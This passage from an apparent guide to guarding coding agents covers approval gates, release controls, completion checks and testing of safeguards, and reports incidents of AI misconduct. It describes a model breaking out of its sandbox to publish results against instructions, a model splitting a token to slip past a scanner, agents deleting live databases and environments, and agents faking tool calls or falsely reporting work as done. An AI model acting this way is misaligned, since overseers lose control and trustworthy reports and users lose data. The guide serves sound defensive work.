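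Approval of the earlier work doesn't extend to publication. The owner may let the agent draft an email to every customer because a bad draft does no harm, but that permission is little evidence that the owner would approve sending it.

Developers disagree about how to decide which actions need approval. In *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one participant would decide by the type of action and its target, arguing that an estimate of the possible damage would come from the same system that the approval step has to check. Another considers reversibility most important. These are only opinions, but the first approach suits publication better because software can look up whether a target is public. Whether a publication can be reversed depends on who has already copied it, which nobody can look up.

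### OpenAI's model and the public pull request

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that published its results against instructions. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when OpenAI's sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then opened the pull request.

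OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was evaluating. The leaked material was a training technique, but closing the pull request would have helped just as little if it had been a customer list.

A rule that lets an agent propose changes but not merge them wouldn't have prevented this, because a pull request to a public repository is visible as soon as it opens. For public repositories, approval has to come before the pull request is opened. The company can also add a barrier beyond the sandbox by not giving the agent access to any login that could post there.

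OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. However, it didn't publish a catch rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

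### Checking the destination

In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do next. The report was the same in both attempts, so checking its contents alone couldn't have distinguished them.

The destination check that Claude Code makes before a push also covers pull requests, and it distinguishes public, private and trusted destinations. The classifier combines this with rules about where secrets and confidential information may go. It can still misjudge a case, but the booking company never needs to publish its code, so a hook can apply a simpler rule without a model:

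```
before a push or pull request:
    ask Git for the full address of the destination
    open that address without logging in
    if a stranger could see the repository: block
    if the site gives no clear answer: block
```

The hook needs the full address because a short name such as "origin" can point anywhere. The hook doesn't cover uploads through a web form, so the network limits have to stop those. Someone could also make a private repository public later, so that change needs approval too.

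Searching outgoing data for passwords is a useful addition, but a persistent agent may evade it. In another OpenAI incident, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

### A release gate, step by step

GitHub's settings can provide most of a release gate, though several of the important ones are off by default.

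**The agent proposes a change but can't merge it.** According to GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. For other agents, the owner can protect the release branch and set how many approvals a pull request needs, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains.

By default, these restrictions don't apply to administrators. An agent that works under the owner's login could push straight to the protected branch, so it needs its own account without administrator rights. Any account that can write to the repository can also report a required test as passed, unless the owner specifies which app must report it. GitHub also accepts a skipped test in place of a passed one.

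**Someone other than the requester approves.** Accountants call this separation of duties, meaning that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. GitHub applies it to Copilot by preventing the user who asked Copilot for a pull request from approving it. Without that rule, a person could get around the ban on approving their own code by having an agent write it.

This is awkward for a company with one owner. The booking company could pay a freelance developer to review the code, while the owner decides whether and when to release it. If the owner has to do both, they can still catch the agent's mistakes but will probably miss any in the original request.

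**The approval covers one exact version.** GitHub records the changes that a reviewer approved. If the setting for dismissing stale approvals is on, GitHub cancels the approval when those changes differ in any way, even if the difference comes from someone else's work on the main branch. A weaker setting keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last contributor approves the newest changes. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals if you're concerned that someone might add new content to a pull request after it's approved. Neither setting puts a time limit on approvals, so the release job has to add one.

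**The production credentials become available only after approval.** In GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an environment is a target such as "production" with its own rules and credentials. A job that needs the environment can't run or read its credentials until a reviewer approves it, and it fails if the reviewer rejects it. The owner can name up to six reviewers, but only one needs to approve. A separate setting prevents people from approving releases they started.

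The owner should also limit which branches can deploy. The "protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if the repository has no protected branches. By default, administrators can override the gate. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes the procedure, in which the administrator leaves a comment and clicks a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying".

For private repositories, GitHub offers required reviewers only on its Enterprise plan. The booking company probably has a cheaper plan, so it can use GitHub to protect the branch and handle the second approval on the release job's own page.

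**The release starts with a small share of users.** If too many of their requests fail, the release job restores the old version. GitHub's gate only controls whether a deployment may start, so the release job or the hosting company has to handle the gradual rollout and the rollback.

### The same gate for software packages

npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, introduced a similar gate in May 2026. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that an automated job can upload a finished package to a queue, where it stays until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The maintainer can restrict the job's permission to the queue, and npm then rejects any attempt to publish directly.

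An npm package can have several publishing configurations, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) warns that they never restrict one another. If one configuration allows direct publishing, a job that matches it can publish directly even when another configuration is stricter. npm's *Staged publishing* notes that staging a new package immediately creates a public placeholder. The code stays hidden, but the package's name could reveal an unannounced product.

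### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs the software its users create. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a declared "code and action freeze". The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

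The freeze existed only as text. SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings that failed to stop the agent from changing code. Lemkin also hadn't known that his preview and development versions shared a database, which gave the agent direct access to live data while it worked. GitHub's branch lock setting would enforce a freeze on code, but the database would have needed its own lock.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit also began automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quoted him. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. Replit's documentation now states that the agent can read the production database through a copy but can't change it.

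When a user publishes an application, Replit still applies structural changes from the development database to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. An agent that deletes a column during development could therefore cause data loss in production when the user publishes. Whoever approves the publication needs to see a list of those changes first.

### The AWS outage and the missing second approval

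In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that a service at AWS had stopped working the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it. AWS normally required a second person's approval for such a change, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

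Amazon disputes this account and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

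The two explanations are compatible. A misconfigured role would explain why the deletion was possible, but not the decision to delete a working system. Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default. But the request goes to the engineer who gave Kiro the job, so it can't replace a second person's approval.

Whatever the cause, Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access. The review addresses the gap that both accounts describe and applies whether a person or an agent makes the change.

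A rule that applied only to AI-assisted work would be harder to enforce, because reviewers can't reliably tell whether someone used AI to write code. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's retail business planned such a rule, which would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that it introduced any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools.

### The booking company's release

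With all the steps in place, the release of the new column might go like this, with invented times and numbers:

1. On Tuesday at 16:00, the agent opens a pull request in the company's private repository. The freelance developer approves it at 17:30.
2. That evening, the owner approves the migration, and the release job adds the column. The old website ignores it, so nothing changes for customers.
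3. On Wednesday at 9:00, when staff are there to answer the phone, the owner approves the release. The approval covers only the version that the developer reviewed and expires at 11:00 if nobody has started the release.
4. The release job receives the password for the hosting service and sends 10% of visitors to the new version for a day.
5. If few bookings fail, the share rises to 50% for another day, then to everyone.

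The site gets 600 booking attempts a day, and 2% normally fail, mostly because of declined cards. On the first day, about 60 attempts go through the new version, so one or two should fail. The job returns everyone to the old version at the fifth failure. On the second day, with about 300 attempts, it does so at the twelfth. If the attempts are independent, these are the chances that each stage reverts the release:

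| Failure rate of the new version | First day (5 of 60) | Second day (12 of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as before | 0.7% | 2% |
| 4% | 9% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | More than 99% |

The first day mainly protects against serious faults. A version that breaks every booking gets reverted after five attempts. If the failure rate rises to 10%, about five extra bookings fail on the first day, compared with 48 if every customer had received the new version. But a version that doubles the failure rate would usually not be reverted on the first day. Reverting at the third failure would catch 43% of such versions but also revert 12% of good ones. A large website can detect small increases in the failure rate within minutes, while a small company has to wait longer or accept more false alarms.

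The error rate also doesn't show bookings that succeed with the wrong price or date. Someone should check a few of the first day's bookings before the share rises.

Going back to the old version takes about a minute, and the new column can stay in the database. The old version doesn't fill in that column, so the release job has to add the contact emails afterwards for bookings made through it during the rollout. A rollback can't recall reminder emails, so they stay off until everyone has the new version, and turning them on requires a separate approval.

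### Delay and rubber stamps

Critics object that approval gates slow down releases and that reviewers eventually approve everything. *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers approved more of agents' pull requests over time, which gives some support to the second objection. Agents may also increase the number of pull requests. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more of them. These users chose the mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase, but someone still has to review the extra work.

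TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. SonarSource, which conducted the survey, sells a code-scanning tool and benefits from such findings. The question was also about checks before a commit, not before a release. If the answers are roughly right, though, the person approving a release will sometimes be the first to read the code carefully.

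npm's gate shows how convenience can weaken an approval. Its website is introducing batches in which a maintainer can approve up to 100 package versions with one confirmation and one second-factor check. This helps a maintainer who has already inspected each package, but it makes skipping the inspection just as easy. If one version in the batch fails, npm doesn't withdraw the others.

For the booking company, the burden of approval depends mostly on how often it releases. If the developer and the owner together spend 20 minutes on each release, one release a week is easy to manage. Five releases a day would take more than eight hours a week, and they would probably start skimming. Combining small changes reduces the number of approvals, but it makes each release harder to review and the cause of any failure harder to trace.

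None of this evidence shows how many bad releases an approval gate prevents. The case for a gate is strongest where approvals are rare and the action is hard to undo, so it is much stronger for a weekly release than for each of the agent's hundreds of commands. Even if the reviewer only skims, the agent can't get the production password until someone approves, and releasing to a few customers first still limits the damage.

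The company can also exempt some changes from approval. Returning to the previous version shouldn't need it, because people have already reviewed that version and customers were using it the day before. The staff can then respond to a fault at night without waking the owner. A new version written to fix the fault still needs approval, however urgent it seems.

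## Checking the work before the agent reports it complete

An agent's claim that its work is done needs to be checked before anyone acts on it, because the release job can return customers to the old website but can't take back a false report. Suppose the booking company's agent writes "Done, the new column is live" while its pull request is still waiting for review. The owner may then turn on the reminder emails that use the column, and the freelance developer may start building on it. If another agent continues the work in a new session, the message may be its only record of the first session.

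Correcting a false report also takes time. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, traced 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's account of its work and the agent admitted a problem, so their sample excludes false reports that nobody noticed. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time.

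### How a completion report goes wrong

Some agents never check their work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that a recognisable check followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files. These figures understate how much of the work is checked, because an agent that makes five edits and then runs the tests once counts as checking one edit in five.

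Other agents check the wrong thing. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version and the new one hadn't started. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, then assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) looked for this in 504 steps of work by coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, as the tasks required. They never added a marker that skips a test, and their code never passed while the original tests failed. This is reassuring for ordinary tasks, though the search couldn't detect new tests that were too easy.

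Even tests that haven't been rigged can pass when the work doesn't meet the request. Yang and colleagues describe a database task that required new, rebuilt and recovered tables to have the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes on any table that already had a certain type of key.

An agent may change its work after checking it. *AgentSWE* (2026) found six unsupported reports about newly built software. In four of them, the agent said the code worked, although the final version had never been run. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

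### How often agents overstate their work

Four studies from 2026 measured false reports in different ways, so their percentages aren't comparable.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and sorted them by type. One type, "inaccurate self-reporting", covers agents that misstate the status of their own work, usually by claiming success too early.

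Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from one of the same collections of sessions and, without waiting for an objection, compared every claim with the agent's records. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or didn't support it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing folders of files, for example before the release of a payments service. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The study then checked whether the agent's final report disclosed the unopened files.

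*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted how often the agent reported success on tasks it had failed in a simulated customer service test.

| Study | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Objections that involved misreported work | 22.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews whose report hid the gap | 80.4% |
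| Advani | Failed tasks that the agent reported as successful | 3% to 48%, depending on the type of task |

The first figure leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that the share of misreporting rose from February 2025 to April 2026, while objections overall became rarer. But when they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, neither rise was large enough to rule out chance. The growing use of command-line agents, which have the higher share, may explain part of the increase.

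For the booking company, 37.2% is the most useful of the four figures, because it comes from ordinary work and doesn't depend on a user complaining. It includes harmless errors, such as a wrong file count, as well as claimed releases that never happened. The developers had all agreed to publish their sessions, so companies with private code may see a different rate.

The 80.4% comes from reviews that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made long, because shorter ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the team had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the work still needed checking.

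### APEXA: no result without an executed call

The most basic completion check is to confirm that the agent ran anything at all. APEXA does this at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility where scientists can use it to request analyses of detector data in ordinary language. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues built it after seeing leading models invent results (*APEXA*, 2026). When asked to compare two calibrations, the models returned a table of measurements, file sizes and a conclusion that the files were identical, although no command had run and the files didn't exist. One cause was the facility's gateway to the models, which can lose a tool call without reporting an error.

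APEXA has one agent with 61 tools on three MCP servers. Ordinary program code sits between the agent and the tools. It first recognises tool calls in the various formats that different models produce, so that it doesn't mistake an oddly written call for none. A guard then works like this:

```
when the agent gives an answer:
    if it contains a tool call but no tool ran:
        withhold the answer, explain the error and make the agent retry
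    if the retries keep failing:
        show "nothing executed" instead of the answer
```

In one run of APEXA, the agent needed a file describing a crystal's structure but couldn't download it because nobody had set up an access key. No tool had returned the file's location, so APEXA reported it missing instead of calculating a result without it.

Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many invented results appeared with and without the guard, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The rule as they describe it might also miss an agent that runs one command and invents the output of another.

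APEXA applies the same principle to the motors that move equipment at the facility. Before it sends a motor command, its code checks the permitted range, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration of any continuous movement. The team tested 50 dangerous requests on each of four models, using a simulated motor controller. With the checks in place, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the rules existed only in the model's instructions, 15 trials produced unsafe commands, nine of which were single moves that were too large.

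The zero follows almost directly from the code, because the requests broke rules that the code enforces. Every request in the test should have been refused, so the test doesn't show how often the checks would block legitimate moves.

Tripathi and colleagues also warn that running a tool isn't enough. One of their fitting programs can report success while returning nearly the value it started with. The booking company could have this problem too, because a command that copies email addresses can finish without an error after matching no customers.

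### Acceptance criteria and the completion hook

The owner should decide what "done" means before the agent starts, because it is easier to be lenient once there is finished work to judge. "The bookings table has a contact email column" is a poor criterion, because an empty column would satisfy it. A better one is "every booking whose customer record contains an email address has that address in the new column". The freelance developer can turn that criterion into a test.

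Anthropic's advice for long-running agents also begins with a written list. One agent breaks the specification into tasks, and a coding agent implements them one at a time. One reason, according to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, is that an agent starting a new session may see earlier progress and declare the whole project finished. Claude also tended to mark features complete after testing only parts of them, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*. In Anthropic's example of a chat application, the agent therefore began each session by sending a message in the running application and checking the reply.

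The acceptance tests belong in a folder that the agent's account can't change. The agent can still write tests of its own, but those don't decide whether it has finished. A hook can run the acceptance tests whenever the agent tries to end its work:

```
when the agent tries to finish:
    if it reports that it is blocked: end the session as "not done"
    copy the exact version it wants to deliver to a clean environment
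    run the acceptance tests there and save the full output
    if all pass: end the session as "ready for review"
    if this is the third failure: end the session as "failed"
    otherwise: tell the agent which criteria failed and let it continue

if a test crashes, times out or doesn't run: count it as failed
```

Testing a clean copy of the work makes it less likely that the tests pass because of forgotten settings on the agent's machine. It also keeps the check from damaging the work. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was told to verify its work and deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed the automatic deployment it had set up, so it failed a task that it had passed without the instruction.

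Any edit made after a check should invalidate its result. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026), a system for writing machine-checked proofs, discards its last successful check when the agent changes the source. *RegenHarness* (2026) applies a similar rule to robots and rejects evidence from an outdated state of the task.

The limit on retries keeps an agent from spending hours on a test it can't pass and reduces the pressure to find a way around the test. The proof-writing system ends a run and marks it as failed if the model stops three times in a row without completing the task. None of these sources compares three attempts with any other number, so the owner can choose a different limit.

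An agent that lacks a password or a decision from the owner should be able to report this immediately, without using up its attempts. Such admissions appear trustworthy. *AgentSWE* examined 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, and the records contradicted none of them.

### Attaching evidence to each claim

A passing test supports only the claims it covers, and an agent's report usually contains others. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim state the version it applies to, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. For the plugin that hung, they suggest reporting that it started by itself with a stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. This records the agent's progress and shows the user what to try next.

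The evidence that work is complete should be the command's full output. In one case, an agent searched a code checker's output for lines containing "Checked", found one with a count of 236 files, and reported "All clean". That line shows only that the check had finished, and the tool can print it even when it finds errors.

The harness should save this output itself, because an agent can forge it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat in a security test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

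Software can check some claims against saved output without using a model. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent must cite a receipt from a successful tool call for every required value in its answer. The software checks that the receipt belongs to the right task, item and date, then repeats the calculation. If anything doesn't match, the agent has to keep working. *ElephantBroker* (2026) also tells the agent which proof is missing, such as a receipt for a deployment.

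*Agentic process evidence* (2026) places a similar check just before deployment, outside the agent. The check looks up the evidence for the exact version about to ship and blocks the release if the evidence is missing, has an invalid signature or cites a log that has changed. The booking company's release job can run a simpler check by confirming that the version it is about to install has the same fingerprint as the one saved with the test results.

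Checking claims written in ordinary prose requires a reader, which can be a language model. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with its records, guided by a list of common misstatements. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 9% of its alarms were false. The same model caught only 60% when the team simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The team both labelled the claims and built the detector, and acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors.

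### Independent review

A reviewer can notice gaps in the tests. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and repairs to real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). In one design, the harness rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and had it check its own work. In another, a separate model inspected the work, ran its own checks without permission to change anything, and reported its findings to the agent.

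| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Cost compared with no added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, in the system prompt | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.94 to 1.08 times |
| Harness rejects completion, agent rechecks | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate model reviews the work | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

Separate review was cheaper than rejection and usually worked at least as well. But rejection in this study only meant telling the agent to look again, so the results don't show how well a hook that runs fixed tests would work. The study measured whether agents solved the tasks, not whether their reports were true.

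Anthropic's later design for long-running work has a planner, a generator that writes the code, and a separate evaluator. InfoQ (2026) reports that its runs go through five to fifteen rounds and can take four hours. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI's Codex as relying on self-review and repeated improvement, and Claude Code as offering hooks for completion checks.

It is less clear how much the reviewer should know about the agent's work. All of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers started with a fresh context. They helped more on Terminal-Bench when they also received a record of the agent's steps, but did better on visual tasks with only the request and the changes. Reading the agent's explanations may help a reviewer find weak points faster, or may lead it to accept a bad excuse.

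In *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer doesn't see the agent's account of its work. When the agent, which operates desktop software, tries to finish, the reviewer receives only the user's request and access to the computer. In one task, the agent had to add 14 events to a calendar. A file in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the reviewer opened the calendar's own storage, found eight, and sent the agent back. The reviewer can send the agent back up to three times.

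This reviewer was good at noticing missing or unsaved work but poor at noticing wrong values. It let through 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. The 76 exclude any faults that it caught and the agent then fully repaired, so its real miss rate is probably lower. Even so, the booking company shouldn't expect such a reviewer to notice a wrong price unless the reviewer can calculate the right one.

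The reviewer should also leave repairs to the agent. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) gives its reviewer read-only access, because a reviewer that fixes the work would then be judging its own changes. Most harnesses can provide such a reviewer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent in which a helper agent starts without the main agent's conversation and the user can restrict the helper's tools.

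### Agents that work towards the check

One objection to all these checks is that an agent under pressure to pass a test may satisfy the test and neglect its purpose. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this, because a grader who sees only a convincing report may reward it as much as finished work. They didn't test this explanation, but it has some support from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still hid what was missing in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Without the same test on earlier models, nobody can tell whether the training helped.

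Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write code that handles only the tested cases. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one set of tasks included two reports of completion for work that passed no hidden tests. But the agent can learn something about the tests from every rejection, so the hook should name the failed criterion without revealing the test data. The developer can also hold back a few tests and run them only once, after the agent has finished. If the work fails these but passes every other test, a person should review it before the agent tries again.

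Hidden tests don't help with a case that nobody considered, such as telephone bookings if the owner and the developer both forgot about them. An independent reviewer might think of them, but a model that reads only the agent's record of its work is a weak safeguard. Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had succeeded at customer service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none exceeded 0.65, because they relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. A simple program that counted words scored 0.83. A reviewer that can open the website and the database has better evidence, because it can check the bookings themselves instead of relying on the agent's description.

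### The booking company's checklist

When the agent opens its pull request on Tuesday afternoon, it can't yet truthfully report that the task is complete. With invented details, the harness might send the owner this:

```
Status:       READY FOR REVIEW, not released
Version:      7f3a91c
Checked:      14 of 14 acceptance tests passed on this version,
              on a copy of staging (full output attached)
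Not checked:  production, live bookings, error rate
Next step:    the developer reviews the pull request
```

The release job handles everything after that, because the agent has no access to production. It marks the task complete only when every line of this list has passed:

| What must be true | How and when the release job checks it |
|---|---|
| The company can return to the old version | On staging, before the release: install the new version, go back to the old one, and make a booking |
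| No booking has disappeared | During the migration: count the rows before and after, with the table locked |
| Customers' email addresses are in the new column | After the migration and again after the rollout: count bookings that lack an address although the customer record has one; the answer must be zero |
| The website runs the approved version | At each stage of the rollout: ask the new servers for their version and compare it with the approved one |
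| A customer can book | At each stage: book a dummy appointment through the new version, check its date, price and email address in the database, then cancel it |
| Bookings don't fail more often than before | For the first 600 attempts after everyone has the new version: fewer than 20 may fail |

The rollback test makes a booking because the old website has to keep working with the new column in place. The second count of email addresses covers bookings made through the old version during the rollout.

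The last line takes about a day. If the new version fails on 2% of attempts, as the old one does, about 12 of the 600 should fail, and the chance of 20 or more failures is 2%. If the failure rate has doubled to 4%, the chance is 83%, compared with 9% on the first day of the rollout.

Everyone gets the new version on Friday at 9:00, so the owner is told that the work is complete on Saturday morning at the earliest. If the twentieth booking fails on Friday evening, the release job returns everyone to the old version and reports that the release failed, even though every acceptance test passed on Tuesday.

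## Testing the safeguards and keeping them switched on

A month after the release, the booking company's logs show no blocked commands. This could mean that the agent has proposed nothing dangerous or that a check has stopped working. An update to the harness may have disabled the hook, or the developer may have switched off the backup check for an urgent fix and forgotten to turn it back on. Chemical plants have the same problem with safety devices that go unused for years, so their engineers test safety functions on a schedule, record every bypass and review the safeguards after each change.

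### Failure on demand

Two international standards set out much of this practice. IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as oil refining. Both rate a rarely needed safety function by its probability of failure on demand. Istec, an industrial supplier, defines this as the probability that a protection layer fails when called upon. For a check on an agent, every dangerous command is a demand, so the closest equivalent is the miss rate, the share of dangerous commands the check fails to catch.

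The standards define four safety integrity levels. A function at level 1 may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A model that misses 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's did on its set of overeager actions, would fall short of level 1. The comparison is loose because the standards use failure on demand for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year, and failures per hour for those needed more often. They also treat programming errors separately, because these don't occur at random as valve wear does.

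Regular tests reduce the probability of failure because a safety function can break without anyone noticing. On average, the fault stays hidden for half the time between two tests:

share of time broken ≈ time between tests ÷ (2 × average time between failures)

Suppose an update silently breaks the hook once every two years. If the owner tests it every month, it is broken for an average of half a month in every 24, or about 2% of the time. Testing weekly would cut this to 0.5%, and testing quarterly would raise it to 6%. A broken hook catches nothing, so these misses add to the ones that occur when it works.

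### How protection layers combine

An industrial plant rarely relies on one safety device. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, explains in its podcast on the IEC 61511 safety standard that engineers first determine how much they need to reduce a risk, then divide that reduction among several independent layers. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the standard's figure of the layers, which run from process design through control systems, alarms and automatic shutdowns to emergency response. The outer layers limit the harm after prevention has failed, as backups do for a database.

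If the layers fail independently, engineers multiply their probabilities of failure. For rough calculations, a table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers gives an ordinary control system a failure probability of 1 in 10 and a relief valve 1 in 100. If something drives up the pressure in a tank once every ten years, both layers will fail to stop it about once in 10,000 years. But if a fault in the control system caused the rise in pressure, engineers can't also count that system as protection.

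Suppose the booking company has a model that misses 17% of dangerous commands and a second check that misses 10%. The result depends on how often the second check fails on the same commands as the first. The last column assumes six dangerous commands a month, as in the earlier example:

| Share of the model's misses that the second check also misses | Dangerous commands that pass both | Number a year |
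|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 5.1% | 3.7 |
| 59% (greatest possible overlap) | 10% | 7.2 |

In the last row, the model misses every command that the second check misses, so the model adds nothing.

If the owner would accept one harmful command getting through every two years, the safeguards together can miss at most 0.7% of harmful commands. Two independent checks would miss more than that, so the company would need a third, independent of the other two, that catches about 60% of what they miss.

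Two checks that read only a command's text are likely to share errors, such as allowing a `make clean` that deletes source code. A login restriction at the database server makes a better second layer.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, even a model and human testers made some of the same errors. If their errors had been independent, about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have got past both auto mode and the testers, but 110 did, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

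### How many test commands are enough

The owner can estimate a check's miss rate by planting harmless commands that look dangerous and counting how many get through. If a check misses 5% of dangerous commands, the probability that it catches all of *n* commands is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. The owner therefore needs 59 catches in a row to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

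| Miss rate the test should rule out | Commands needed with no misses | Commands needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Even a good check will often fail the test. A check that misses only 1% of dangerous commands has a 55% chance of catching all 59. A single miss doesn't prove that the check is bad, but the owner then needs 34 more catches to support the same claim.

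The model's 17% miss rate has the same problem, because with only 52 cases its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. If an independent check misses 10% of dangerous commands, the model and the check together could let through 0.9% to 3% of them.

These calculations assume that the planted commands resemble what the agent proposes. Planting 59 versions of `rm -rf` is closer to running one test than 59. Fixed rules don't need a sample, because they give the same answer every time. For the backup check, the owner can try one backup that is 59 minutes old and another that is 61, and confirm that the check blocks only the second.

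### How often people switch the checks off

A check's miss rate means little if the check isn't running. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

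62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers where the agent could do little harm, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The figures date from before auto mode became the default.

Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. If someone leaves auto mode to review production commands by hand, Python scripts may then run without any check. The owner should delete these broad rules.

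### Why workers defeat machine guards

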